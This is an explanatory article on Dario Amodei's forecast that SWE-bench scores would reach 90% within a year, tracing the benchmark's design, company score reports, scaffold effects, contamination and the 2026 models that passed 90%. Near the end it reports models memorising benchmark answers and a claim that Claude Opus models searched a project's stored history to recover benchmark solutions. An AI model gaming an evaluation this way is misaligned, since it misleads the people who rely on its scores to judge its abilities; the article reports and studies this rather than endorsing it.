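# Amodei's forecast that SWE-bench scores would rise from 50% to 90% within a year

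## What Amodei said in November 2024, and the test he was talking about

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In an interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman published on 11 November 2024, he forecast that AI models would score 90% on SWE-bench within a year. SWE-bench tests whether a model can resolve real software issues. The best models at the time scored about 50%. A year later the best ordinary score was about 77%, and the first score above 90% came in April 2026.

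Amodei named a test, a number and a date, but his forecast is still not easy to check. SWE-bench exists in several versions, a model's score depends heavily on the software around it, and he made the forecast twice, in different words and with different deadlines.

### How a task works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from the public history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. These projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and either merge or reject. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after each code change and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to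 passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The code averages about 438,000 lines. The reference solution, which is the human developers' own fix, changes about 33 of them.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces it. The issue reports that a function called `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The user pasted in the few lines of code that trigger the crash, along with the error message: the function tries to use a variable, `kern`, that does not yet have a value. The model has to find `kernS` in the library, work out how the variable comes to be empty, and edit the code. A grading program then applies the edit and runs a test that the model has never seen:

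`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The function must now return the expression instead of crashing. The program also runs tests that passed before the fix, typically about 50, to check that the edit has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if all these hidden tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

SWE-bench gives no partial credit. In a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, a model trained by Jimenez and colleagues edited the right function but wrote the fix as if a certain configuration setting were always on. One hidden test ran with the setting off, so the model failed the task.

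### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

Hidden tests can also reject good solutions. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that a function ignored one of its options. The hidden test required the function to give a warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. The user's report does not mention a warning, so a model would have had to guess the wording.

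OpenAI worked with the researchers who had made SWE-bench to remove tasks like this one. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original test, with three reviewers for each task. Each reviewer rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or more on either scale. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks.

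That leaves about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then filled the set up to 500 at random. It released the result in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, the version that most AI companies report. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later described flaws that the reviewers had missed. Most of the tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

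### What Amodei said

The date of the interview is on the episode page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dario Amodei* (2024). The wording is in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, which was typed by a person and carries a warning that it may contain errors. SWE-bench scores come up three times in the interview.

At 19:28 Amodei argues that AI is closing in on human ability fast. He says that an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October, "gets something like 50% on SWE-bench", and that the best score at the beginning of the year was "3 or 4%". He then predicts, "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%", and adds, "I mean, I don't know, but might even be less than that." Within a minute he asks whether the curve will continue, and grants that there are many reasons it might not.

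At 36:12, Amodei is answering Fridman's question about what made the new Sonnet better at programming. He explains SWE-bench, then says, "We have internal benchmarks where we measure the same thing". On these, he says, the model may run and edit anything it likes, and "it's that benchmark" on which models have gone from 3% to about 50%. Taken literally, he is saying that both figures come from a private Anthropic test. More likely he confused the internal benchmarks with SWE-bench, since he had already given the same figures for SWE-bench by name, and Anthropic had just published a score of 49% on the public test.

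Amodei acknowledges that people can game a benchmark, but says a score of 100% by a model that nobody had over-trained for the test would probably be "a real and serious increase in programming ability". He suspects that a score of "90, 95%" would represent "ability to autonomously do a significant fraction of software engineering tasks".

In the last passage, at 2:30:52, Amodei answers a question about the future of programming. He expects programming to change faster than other fields, partly because the people who build AI are programmers, and partly because a model can run the code it writes and see what happens. He repeats the figures, this time as 3% in January and 50% in October. He says progress is on an S-curve and will soon slow, because "you can only get to 100%". Even so, he guesses that in another ten months models will "probably get pretty close", and says, "We'll be at least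 90%."

Amodei starts on a further guess, mentions 2026 and 2027, and breaks off to complain about people on Twitter who "crop out these numbers and get rid of the caveats". When he resumes, he is talking about narrowly defined coding work in general, so the two years seem to belong to that broader guess and do not extend the deadline for SWE-bench.

Quoting only the words "in another year we'll probably be at 90%" changes Amodei's forecast, though not always in the direction he feared. The quotation is accurate, but it leaves out "I don't know" and his doubts about whether the curve would hold, which makes him sound surer than he was. It also leaves out his later version, which is harder to meet because it allows ten months instead of twelve and makes 90% a minimum. Counted from the day of publication, the year ended on 11 November 2025 and the ten months in about the second week of September.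 If the ten months run from the October scores he was citing, they ended in August.

By "Might even be less than that", Amodei may have meant that reaching 90% could take less than a year, or that the score after a year could be below 90%. The first reading is more natural, because "even" suggests a stronger claim and because he shortened the deadline two hours later. But the words "I don't know, but" would fit the second reading, and the transcript doesn't settle which he meant.

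### Checking the 3% and the 50%

Amodei doesn't say "Verified" in any of these passages, but his figure of 50% comes from SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49% on that benchmark, where the previous best was 45%. The score depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and passes back the results of its actions. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the public leaderboard of 15 December 2024, on which the same model has scores from 46.2% to 53.0% in different scaffolds. It scored 38% in a separate run by researchers at Princeton, reported on Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

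The starting figure of "3 or 4%" is a point or two too high for the original test in January 2024. Verified did not exist then, and the best published score on the original test was 1.96%, by Anthropic's older model Claude 2. That was still the record in March, when Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, announced a score of 13.86% for a coding agent from the start-up Cognition. Jimenez and colleagues do list 3.79% for Claude 3 Opus on the original test, and 3.00% for Claude 2 on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, but Claude 3 Opus and SWE-bench Lite both came out in March 2024.

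The figure is about right for Verified. Several early systems have scores on both versions of the test, because people later ran them on Verified or regraded their old answers. One is SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists SWE-agent's GPT-4 entry under the date 2 April 2024.

| System | Original test | Verified | Ratio | Scores from |
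|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with simple retrieval | 1.31% | 2.8% | 2.1 | Jimenez and colleagues; Yu and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus with simple retrieval | 3.79% | 7.0% | 1.8 | Jimenez and colleagues; Yu and colleagues |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 12.47% | 22.4% | 1.8 | SWE-bench; Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with the scaffold Agentless | 16% | 33.2% | 2.1 | OpenAI |

Moving to Verified roughly doubles a score. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the removal of impossible tasks rather than a shift towards easy ones, since scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty. At that ratio, Claude 2's 1.96% would have been about 4% on Verified, so the change of test accounts for a couple of points at most of the rise Amodei described. His start and end points are therefore more comparable than the published record suggests.

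Anthropic's own published series mixes two versions of the test. *The case for targeted regulation*, its policy post from October 2024, tells governments that Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks in October 2023, that Devin solved 13.5% in March 2024, and that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% that October. The first two scores are from the original test (Devin's from a random quarter of it), but the last is from Verified, and the post does not mention the switch. Halving the 49% to put it on the original scale gives about 25%, in line with the 20% that OpenAI gave as the top score on that test in early August 2024. Progress was still very fast, about twelvefold in a year on either version, but the final jump in Anthropic's series is about three times as large as it would have been on the original test.

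The change of scaffold matters more than the change of test. Claude 2 scored 1.96% under conditions that made it almost impossible to do well. A keyword search picked files from the project, and the model had to write its fix from those files in one go, without running any code. With a typical limit on the amount of text, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. More than half of the fixes Claude 2 wrote were so badly formatted that the grading program could not apply them. The scaffold Anthropic used in October 2024 was also simple, but it let the model run commands, search the project itself, edit files with a dedicated tool, and try again after a failure, sometimes over more than a hundred steps.

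Results for Claude 3 Opus show how much the scaffold mattered, because people ran the same model in several ways on Verified. It scored 7.0% with keyword search, 18.2% in SWE-agent, and 22% in Anthropic's October scaffold. In that same October scaffold, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the summer of 2024, scored 33%, and the updated one scored 49%. So of the climb of about 45 points, from an estimated 4% to 49%, roughly 3 points came from the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, 15 from the better scaffold, and 27 from the newer models, or about a third from the scaffold and two thirds from the models. This split is only approximate, since a good scaffold probably helps more when the model is good at using tools, and a different order of steps would give different shares.

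Amodei was extrapolating from past scores, and a rise that came partly from a one-off improvement in scaffolds is a poor guide to the next year. Even so, his forecast was cautious by his own figures. Scores had risen 47 points in ten months, and at that rate they would go from 50% to 90% in eight and a half months. On a logistic curve, the standard form of the S-curve he mentioned, they would take a little over six months.

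The fairer baseline is Anthropic's own models tested in a single scaffold, which rose from 22% for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to 49% for the updated Sonnet in October. A straight line through those two points reaches 90% after about eleven more months, in September 2025. On a logistic curve, the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), grow by the same amount each month. They rose from −1.27 to −0.04 in seven months and would take about thirteen more to reach 2.20, the value at 90%, in November 2025. Both dates are close to the two deadlines Amodei set, so correcting his imprecise starting figure would not have changed his forecast much.

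## The scores from November 2024 to the end of 2025

SWE-bench scores had not reached 90% by either deadline in Amodei's forecast. The best ordinary score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9% when his ten months ended in September 2025, and 77.2% when the year ended on 11 November. These scores were about 15 and 13 points below the forecast, and no reasonable choice of scaffold or counting method closes either gap.

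### The record

An ordinary score allows a model one attempt per task. Anthropic also published higher scores from parallel attempts, a method described in its *Introducing Claude 4*, in which the model writes several fixes for the same task. Anthropic discards any that break the tests already visible in the project, and a separate scoring model picks the best of the rest. Neither step uses the hidden tests. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, called the presentation arguably misleading because customers could not easily do the same.

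OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and reported a score of 71.7%, which Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* puts 22.8 points above that of its predecessor, o1. But according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), this was the best of five attempts, so o3 got credit for a task if any of its five fixes passed the hidden tests. This is more generous than ordinary scoring, because a developer fixing a real bug has no hidden tests to show which fix works. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had an ordinary score of 69.1%.

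| Date | Model | Ordinary score | Several attempts | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49.0% | – | 500 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (announced) | – | 71.7% (best of five) | – |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 489 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 (released) | 69.1% | – | 477 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 500 |
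| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 500 |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | – | 500 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | – | 477 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 500 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | – | – |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | – | – |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – | 500 |

Most of these figures come from the company that made the model. The exceptions are the two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which come from the cloud company Vercel, and the scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5.

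### The two deadlines

At the first deadline, in September 2025, the highest score was GPT-5's 74.9% (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025), which was 15.1 points below the forecast. Anthropic's best model, Opus 4.1, had scored 74.5% (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.1*, 2025), which was 15.5 points below. Both models came out in the first week of August, so both shortfalls are the same if the ten months ended in late August.

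At the forecast's deadline, 11 November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 held the record with 77.2%. Fortune (2025) had reported its release on 29 September. The score was 12.8 points short of 90%, or 64 of the 500 tasks. The model also scored 78.2% when Anthropic let it work with more text at once, but Anthropic kept the lower figure as its main result because that setup had been linked to recent technical problems. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 all came out within two weeks after the deadline, but the best score by then was 80.9%, still 9.1 points short.

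Counting scores from parallel attempts raises the best result to 80.2% at the first deadline and 82.0% at the second, still 9.8 and 8.0 points short of 90%.

Outside scaffolds would not have made the forecast correct either, although they often achieved higher scores with a model than its maker did. In late December 2024, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third on the public leaderboard with OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and ninth with Anthropic's own, according to Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Binksmith and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the best score as of the end of 2025. Their question allowed one attempt per task and included outside scaffolds; the record they gave as a starting point belonged to a coding agent from Amazon. They resolved the question at 80.9%, the score of Opus 4.5. Unless they overlooked an entry, nobody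 had beaten 80.9% with a single attempt by the end of 2025, seven weeks after Amodei's later deadline.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run many models on the benchmark. Early in 2026, it found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of them, so even picking the best fix for each task from all the models' attempts would have given a score below 90%.

### Why the scores are not strictly comparable

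A gap of a point or two between rows of the table means little, because each company chose its own scaffold, and Epoch AI considers the scaffold as important to the score as the model. Anthropic kept its scaffold nearly constant, and for the Claude 4 models it dropped only a planning tool that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used. But it adjusted the instructions, telling Sonnet 4.5 to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests before attempting the problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and noted that the same prompt had not helped o3.

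Scores also vary slightly depending on which company hosts the model. In Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, Sonnet 4.5's scores in the same scaffold differed by up to 1.2 points between providers.

Some scores also cover fewer than the full 500 tasks. OpenAI omitted 23 because their solutions did not run reliably on its computers. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the remaining 477, or about 357 tasks. Its score on all 500 could have been anywhere from 71.4%, if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, to 76.0%, if it had solved them all. It could therefore have been above or below Opus 4.1's score, which Anthropic measured on all 500. The actual effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons, calculated that this would move the score of the smaller model GPT-5 mini from 59.9% to 59.8%.

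Companies could also choose which of their scores to advertise. Anthropic's customer page *The best AI for developers* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70.3%, its score from parallel attempts. By ordinary scores, the record rose 11 points in the six months between that model's release and GPT-5's, but comparing the advertised 70.3% with GPT-5's 74.9% would make the rise look like less than five points.

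Independent tests remove most of these differences but produce lower scores. The SWE-bench team runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, which provides only a command line, and does not tune the setup to raise scores. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run in which Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.8%, each about four points below Anthropic's own figure. Of the top ten models in that run, Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score among those available on 11 November 2025. By this measure, Amodei's forecast for that date was about 17 points too high instead of 13.

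### How much progress slowed

At the pace Amodei described, a straight line from 50% passes 90% after 8.5 months and reaches 100% after 10.6. Scores can't exceed 100%, so describing the whole year requires a curve that levels off, such as an S-curve.

The odds are the number of tasks a model solves for each one it fails. If log-odds grow steadily, the odds grow by the same factor every month. The odds are about 1 to 32 at a score of 3% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so they had grown by a factor of 1.42 a month. Another year at that pace would give odds of about 65 to 1, or a score of 98%.

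| Path from 50% in November 2024 | Monthly growth in odds | Monthly gain in log-odds | Score after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace continued | × 1.42 | 0.35 | 98% |
| Amodei's forecast | × 1.20 | 0.18 | 90% |
| What happened | × 1.11 | 0.10 | 77.2% |

A forecast of 90% therefore already assumed that progress would slow to about half its earlier pace. It slowed to about 30%.

However, better scaffolds had inflated the earlier pace. In a single scaffold, Anthropic's models had gained only about 0.18 a month in log-odds. Progress up to the November deadline was a little under 60% as fast as that, which is still a marked slowdown but a much smaller one.

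The slowdown also came late in the forecast year. Anthropic launched the Claude 4 models on 22 May 2025, just over halfway through it (Axios, *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). A straight line from 50% to 90% would have put the record at about 71% by then, and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. An S-curve between the same points, which rises faster at first, would have put it at about 76%. So in May scores were either on schedule or three to four points behind, depending on the shape of the curve.

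Most of the shortfall built up over the following months. From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the record without parallel attempts rose 4.5 points in four months. The best score with parallel attempts rose only 1.8 points, from 80.2% to 82.0%, after rising almost ten points between February and May. Flawed tests in some of the remaining tasks may partly explain the slowdown, since even a very skilled programmer couldn't reliably pass them.

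### Other forecasters made the same mistake

Binksmith and colleagues ran their survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received forecasts from 421 people. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, against an actual 80.9%, so it was 7.1 points too high. Amodei's 90%, held to the same date, would have been 9.1 points too high. The respondents came only two points closer than he did, although many of them had seen the announcement of o3 and he, speaking in November, had not. (He may of course have known about unreleased models at Anthropic.)

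*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of future AI progress which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, did worse over a shorter period. It predicted that scores would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, by the middle of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares this with the 74.5% of Opus 4.1, a rise of 2.5 points, and calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

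That starting point looks like o3's 71.7%, which probably misled people. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the figure in their own survey because it came from five attempts. They put the best single-attempt score at 62% at the end of December 2024 and 70% in early May 2025. Anyone who took o3's announced score as the state of the art that winter started about ten points too high. Some respondents, however, started from the 55% that the survey had shown before its organisers updated it, which should have lowered the median, but the median was still too high.

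Epoch AI read some respondents' written explanations. Some expected the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to be especially good at this kind of task. Others pointed out that companies were training with this benchmark in mind, and that Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model. A third group argued that scores tend to climb quickly in the steep part of the S-curve. They therefore forecast a score near 90%, where they expected scores to level off.

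Epoch AI thinks all of these arguments were broadly right, and finds it "slightly puzzling" that scores did not end the year closer to 90%. It doubts that flawed tasks kept scores at 80%, since it estimates that only 5 to 10% of the tasks have errors. Its best guesses are that models still could not solve some of the problems, or that the result was partly chance. It advises forecasters not to change their views much.

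The advice is reasonable for forecasts of AI in general, since the same respondents predicted scores on other tests well. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges (62% forecast, 82% actual). General over-optimism about AI therefore does not explain why their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

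## How models passed 90% in 2026, and the dispute over what the score measures

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified six weeks before a model first scored above 90% on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI also asked other companies to stop reporting scores on the test.

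### OpenAI's audit

The record had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were limiting progress. It picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or human. All 82 had passed the screening by three developers in 2024.

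In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix, even though others work just as well. One example is pylint-4551, from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. In the issue, a user asks for Pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does.

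In another 26 tasks, the tests check for things the issue doesn't ask for. One of these, sympy-18199, comes from a pull request that fixed three problems with a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic. The issue describes only one of the problems, a missing solution at zero, but the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the problem described in the issue but failed on the other two. The remaining seven flawed tasks have various other faults.

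Tests can also be too lenient, which raises scores. In *UTBoost*, Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests and found 345 wrong fixes from the SWE-bench leaderboards that had passed the original tests.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so both the issues and their solutions can end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested for signs of it by giving models the text of an issue, without any of the project's code, and asking which file needed changing. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside SWE-bench. The gap suggests the models relied on memory, though perhaps of well-known projects in general rather than of particular fixes.

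OpenAI first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, fail without a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in the test. GPT-5 could see the reference solution and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce whatever it had memorized. One judge model rated each answer for contamination, another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the worst cases that OpenAI published.

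All three models had memorized something, but the published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the corrected line of code. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition from the reference solution, which also covers a missing password, though the hint did not mention one. Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, including a comment. But the fix deleted those lines, so any model attempting the task would find them in the project anyway, and GPT-5's question had already described the change. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so its examples prove that contamination exists but do not measure its effect on scores.

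### The models that passed 90%

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 90%. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, almost five months after the later deadline in Amodei's forecast. Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. This is an average over five runs, so it counts as an ordinary score. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8% in February, no better than the record set in November 2025.

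| Date (2026) | Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 58.6% |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
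| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 81.2% |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's system cards. For other companies' models, the cards use scores from those companies or from public leaderboards. The scores for Opus 4.7 come from a comparison by the software vendor Bind. CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026* (2026) reports the Verified score for GPT-5.5, which the testing company Vals.ai measured. Every score above 90% is Anthropic's measurement of its own model.

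Only selected partners in a cybersecurity programme could use Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was the first model above 90% that Anthropic released for general use, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported in June. Mythos 5, also limited to selected partners, scored half a point higher. Anthropic says it routes some Fable 5 requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 for safety reasons, which slightly lowers some of Fable 5's scores.

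The highest published score seems to be the 96.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic left SWE-bench Verified out of the results when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Stronger models have followed, including Opus 5.5, which *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) covered later that month. They may well score higher, but Opus 5 left only about 20 tasks unsolved.

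### How a model can beat an apparent ceiling

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% (418 of 500). Point Estimate's May 2026 blog post *How good is Mythos?* compares this ceiling with Mythos Preview's 93.9%. The model failed about 30 tasks in an average run, so even if all of these were flawed, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. By the same arithmetic, Opus 5 must have passed at least 62, and the 90% that Amodei forecast would require passing at least 32.

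In *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter had thought it clear that scores would level off well below 100%, and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

Point Estimate favours memorisation as the explanation. It argues that Anthropic's claim that memorisation did not drive the improvement is probably incompatible with OpenAI's findings. A model that has memorised the developers' fixes can name its function `get_annotation` and solve the right three problems in SymPy.

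A model can also pass a flawed task without having memorised the fix. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might guess the name `get_annotation`. A thorough model might repair neighbouring faults in the SymPy function without being asked, and so pass tests that check more than the task describes. Anthropic's newer models tend to do more than a task requires. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch, it found that the model had added input checks and error messages that nobody had asked for. These additions made it fail hidden tests, so thoroughness can also lower a model's score.

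GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` falls between the two. The model remembered Django's release notes, which many professional Django developers have also read. This knowledge is useful for work on Django but would not help with a new or private project.

Models may also cheat by searching a project's stored history, which can contain the developers' later fix. Epoch AI deletes that history before its own runs and blocks internet access. According to Machine Herald's *DeepSWE Benchmark Puts GPT-5.5 First* (2026), an AI-written news report, the start-up Datacurve caught Claude Opus models using this method to recover benchmark solutions. That finding is not evidence that Mythos Preview, a different model, did the same.

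Finally, OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. Epoch AI's estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks have errors implies 25 to 50 faulty tasks and a ceiling of 90 to 95%. The lower estimate largely explains Mythos Preview's score, but not Opus 5's. Opus 5 failed only 20 tasks, so it must have passed at least 5 faulty ones if there are 25, and at least 30 if there are 50.

OpenAI's own results show that its 82 flawed tasks did not set a firm limit on scores. It selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 "almost impossible" tasks while scoring no more than 80.9% overall, the record at the time. Suppose those 31 were among the 82, and GPT-5.2 solved them in a single run. It then failed at most 51 flawed tasks and at least 40 sound ones. A model that did equally well on the flawed tasks and solved every sound one would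 have scored 89.8%. On these assumptions, better programming alone could have raised scores from about 80% to almost 90%, which fits Epoch AI's doubt that flawed tasks held scores at 80% in 2025. Only scores above 89.8% would require solving more of the flawed tasks.

Faulty tests alone also cannot bring Mythos Preview below 90%. Even if all 82 flawed tasks are dropped and all of its roughly 30 failures were among the other 418, it solved 92.7% of those. The flawed tasks matter mainly as evidence of memorization. A model that had learned their answers from public code would probably have learned the answers to many sound tasks there too, and nobody knows how many of those it could have solved without having seen the answers.

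The flaws make more difference to the scores from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the record holder at Amodei's later deadline, failed 114 tasks. Its score on the sound tasks alone could be anywhere from 72.7%, if it somehow passed all the flawed ones, to 92.3%, if it failed them all. The top of that range is above the 90% he forecast, but the published scores don't show where in the range the true figure falls.

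### Anthropic's test for memorised solutions

Anthropic had looked for memorised solutions before it published the 93.9%. A Claude model compares each fix with the reference solution and estimates the probability that the fix came from memory. Identical code counts as evidence if there were other ways to write it, and so does a comment with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic tells the model to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler check looks for comments copied word for word. If either check flags an attempt by any of the models being compared, Anthropic removes that task for all of them and recalculates the scores.

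At the reference threshold of 0.7, this filter removes 8 to 15% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. Filtering narrows Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points before filtering, so at least 9.6 points remained. Anthropic tried the whole range of thresholds and reports a substantial lead at all of them.

Anthropic concedes that the filter is imperfect. It had tried to remove benchmark answers from the training data, but still found signs of memorisation in all three SWE-bench tests it examined. On one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions of the reference solution. Anthropic says its results are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks that older models failed. In the system card, it first writes that memorisation is "not a primary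 explanation" for the improvement, but later makes the stronger claim that memorisation "does not explain" it.

A lead that remains after filtering is evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. It is much weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right score, because memory could have raised both models' scores by a similar amount. The filter also looks for fixes that resemble the reference solution, so it could miss a model that remembered that Django needs a parameter called `edit_only` but wrote the rest of the code itself.

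Mythos Preview's score stayed roughly level as the filter removed tasks, which leaves the puzzle about the ceiling largely unresolved. If the filter removed 8% of SWE-bench Verified, 460 tasks were left. Even if every removed task was among the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed, 42 flawed tasks remained and the ceiling rose only to 91%. If the filter removed 15%, the ceiling could have reached 98%, but only if nearly all the removed tasks were flawed.

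Even the lead that remains after filtering is weaker evidence than it looks. Point Estimate cites a critique by K. Matthew Dupree, who simulated the method and found that if the detector is sometimes wrong, the method can consistently credit a model with real improvement when all of its gains came from memory. Mythos Preview's lead is about 65 tasks. If, for example, it had memorised all of them, and the filter removed 20 of them along with 20 tasks that both models solved, it would still lead by 45 tasks out of 460, or 9.8 points. That is a drop of about 3.3 points, which is within the range Anthropic reported.

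The example shows only that Anthropic's result is compatible with a lead based on memory. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview made consistent gains on private programming tests that were not in any training data, which would count against that explanation. Point Estimate suggests checking more directly by giving the model only the description of a task, without the code, and seeing whether it can explain the solution.

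### SWE-bench Pro as a cross-check

OpenAI instead recommends SWE-bench Pro, a test from Scale AI. Its tasks need larger changes, often across several files. The 731 public tasks come from projects with strict open-source licences, which make their code less likely to appear in training data. When OpenAI prompted models about this test, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution.

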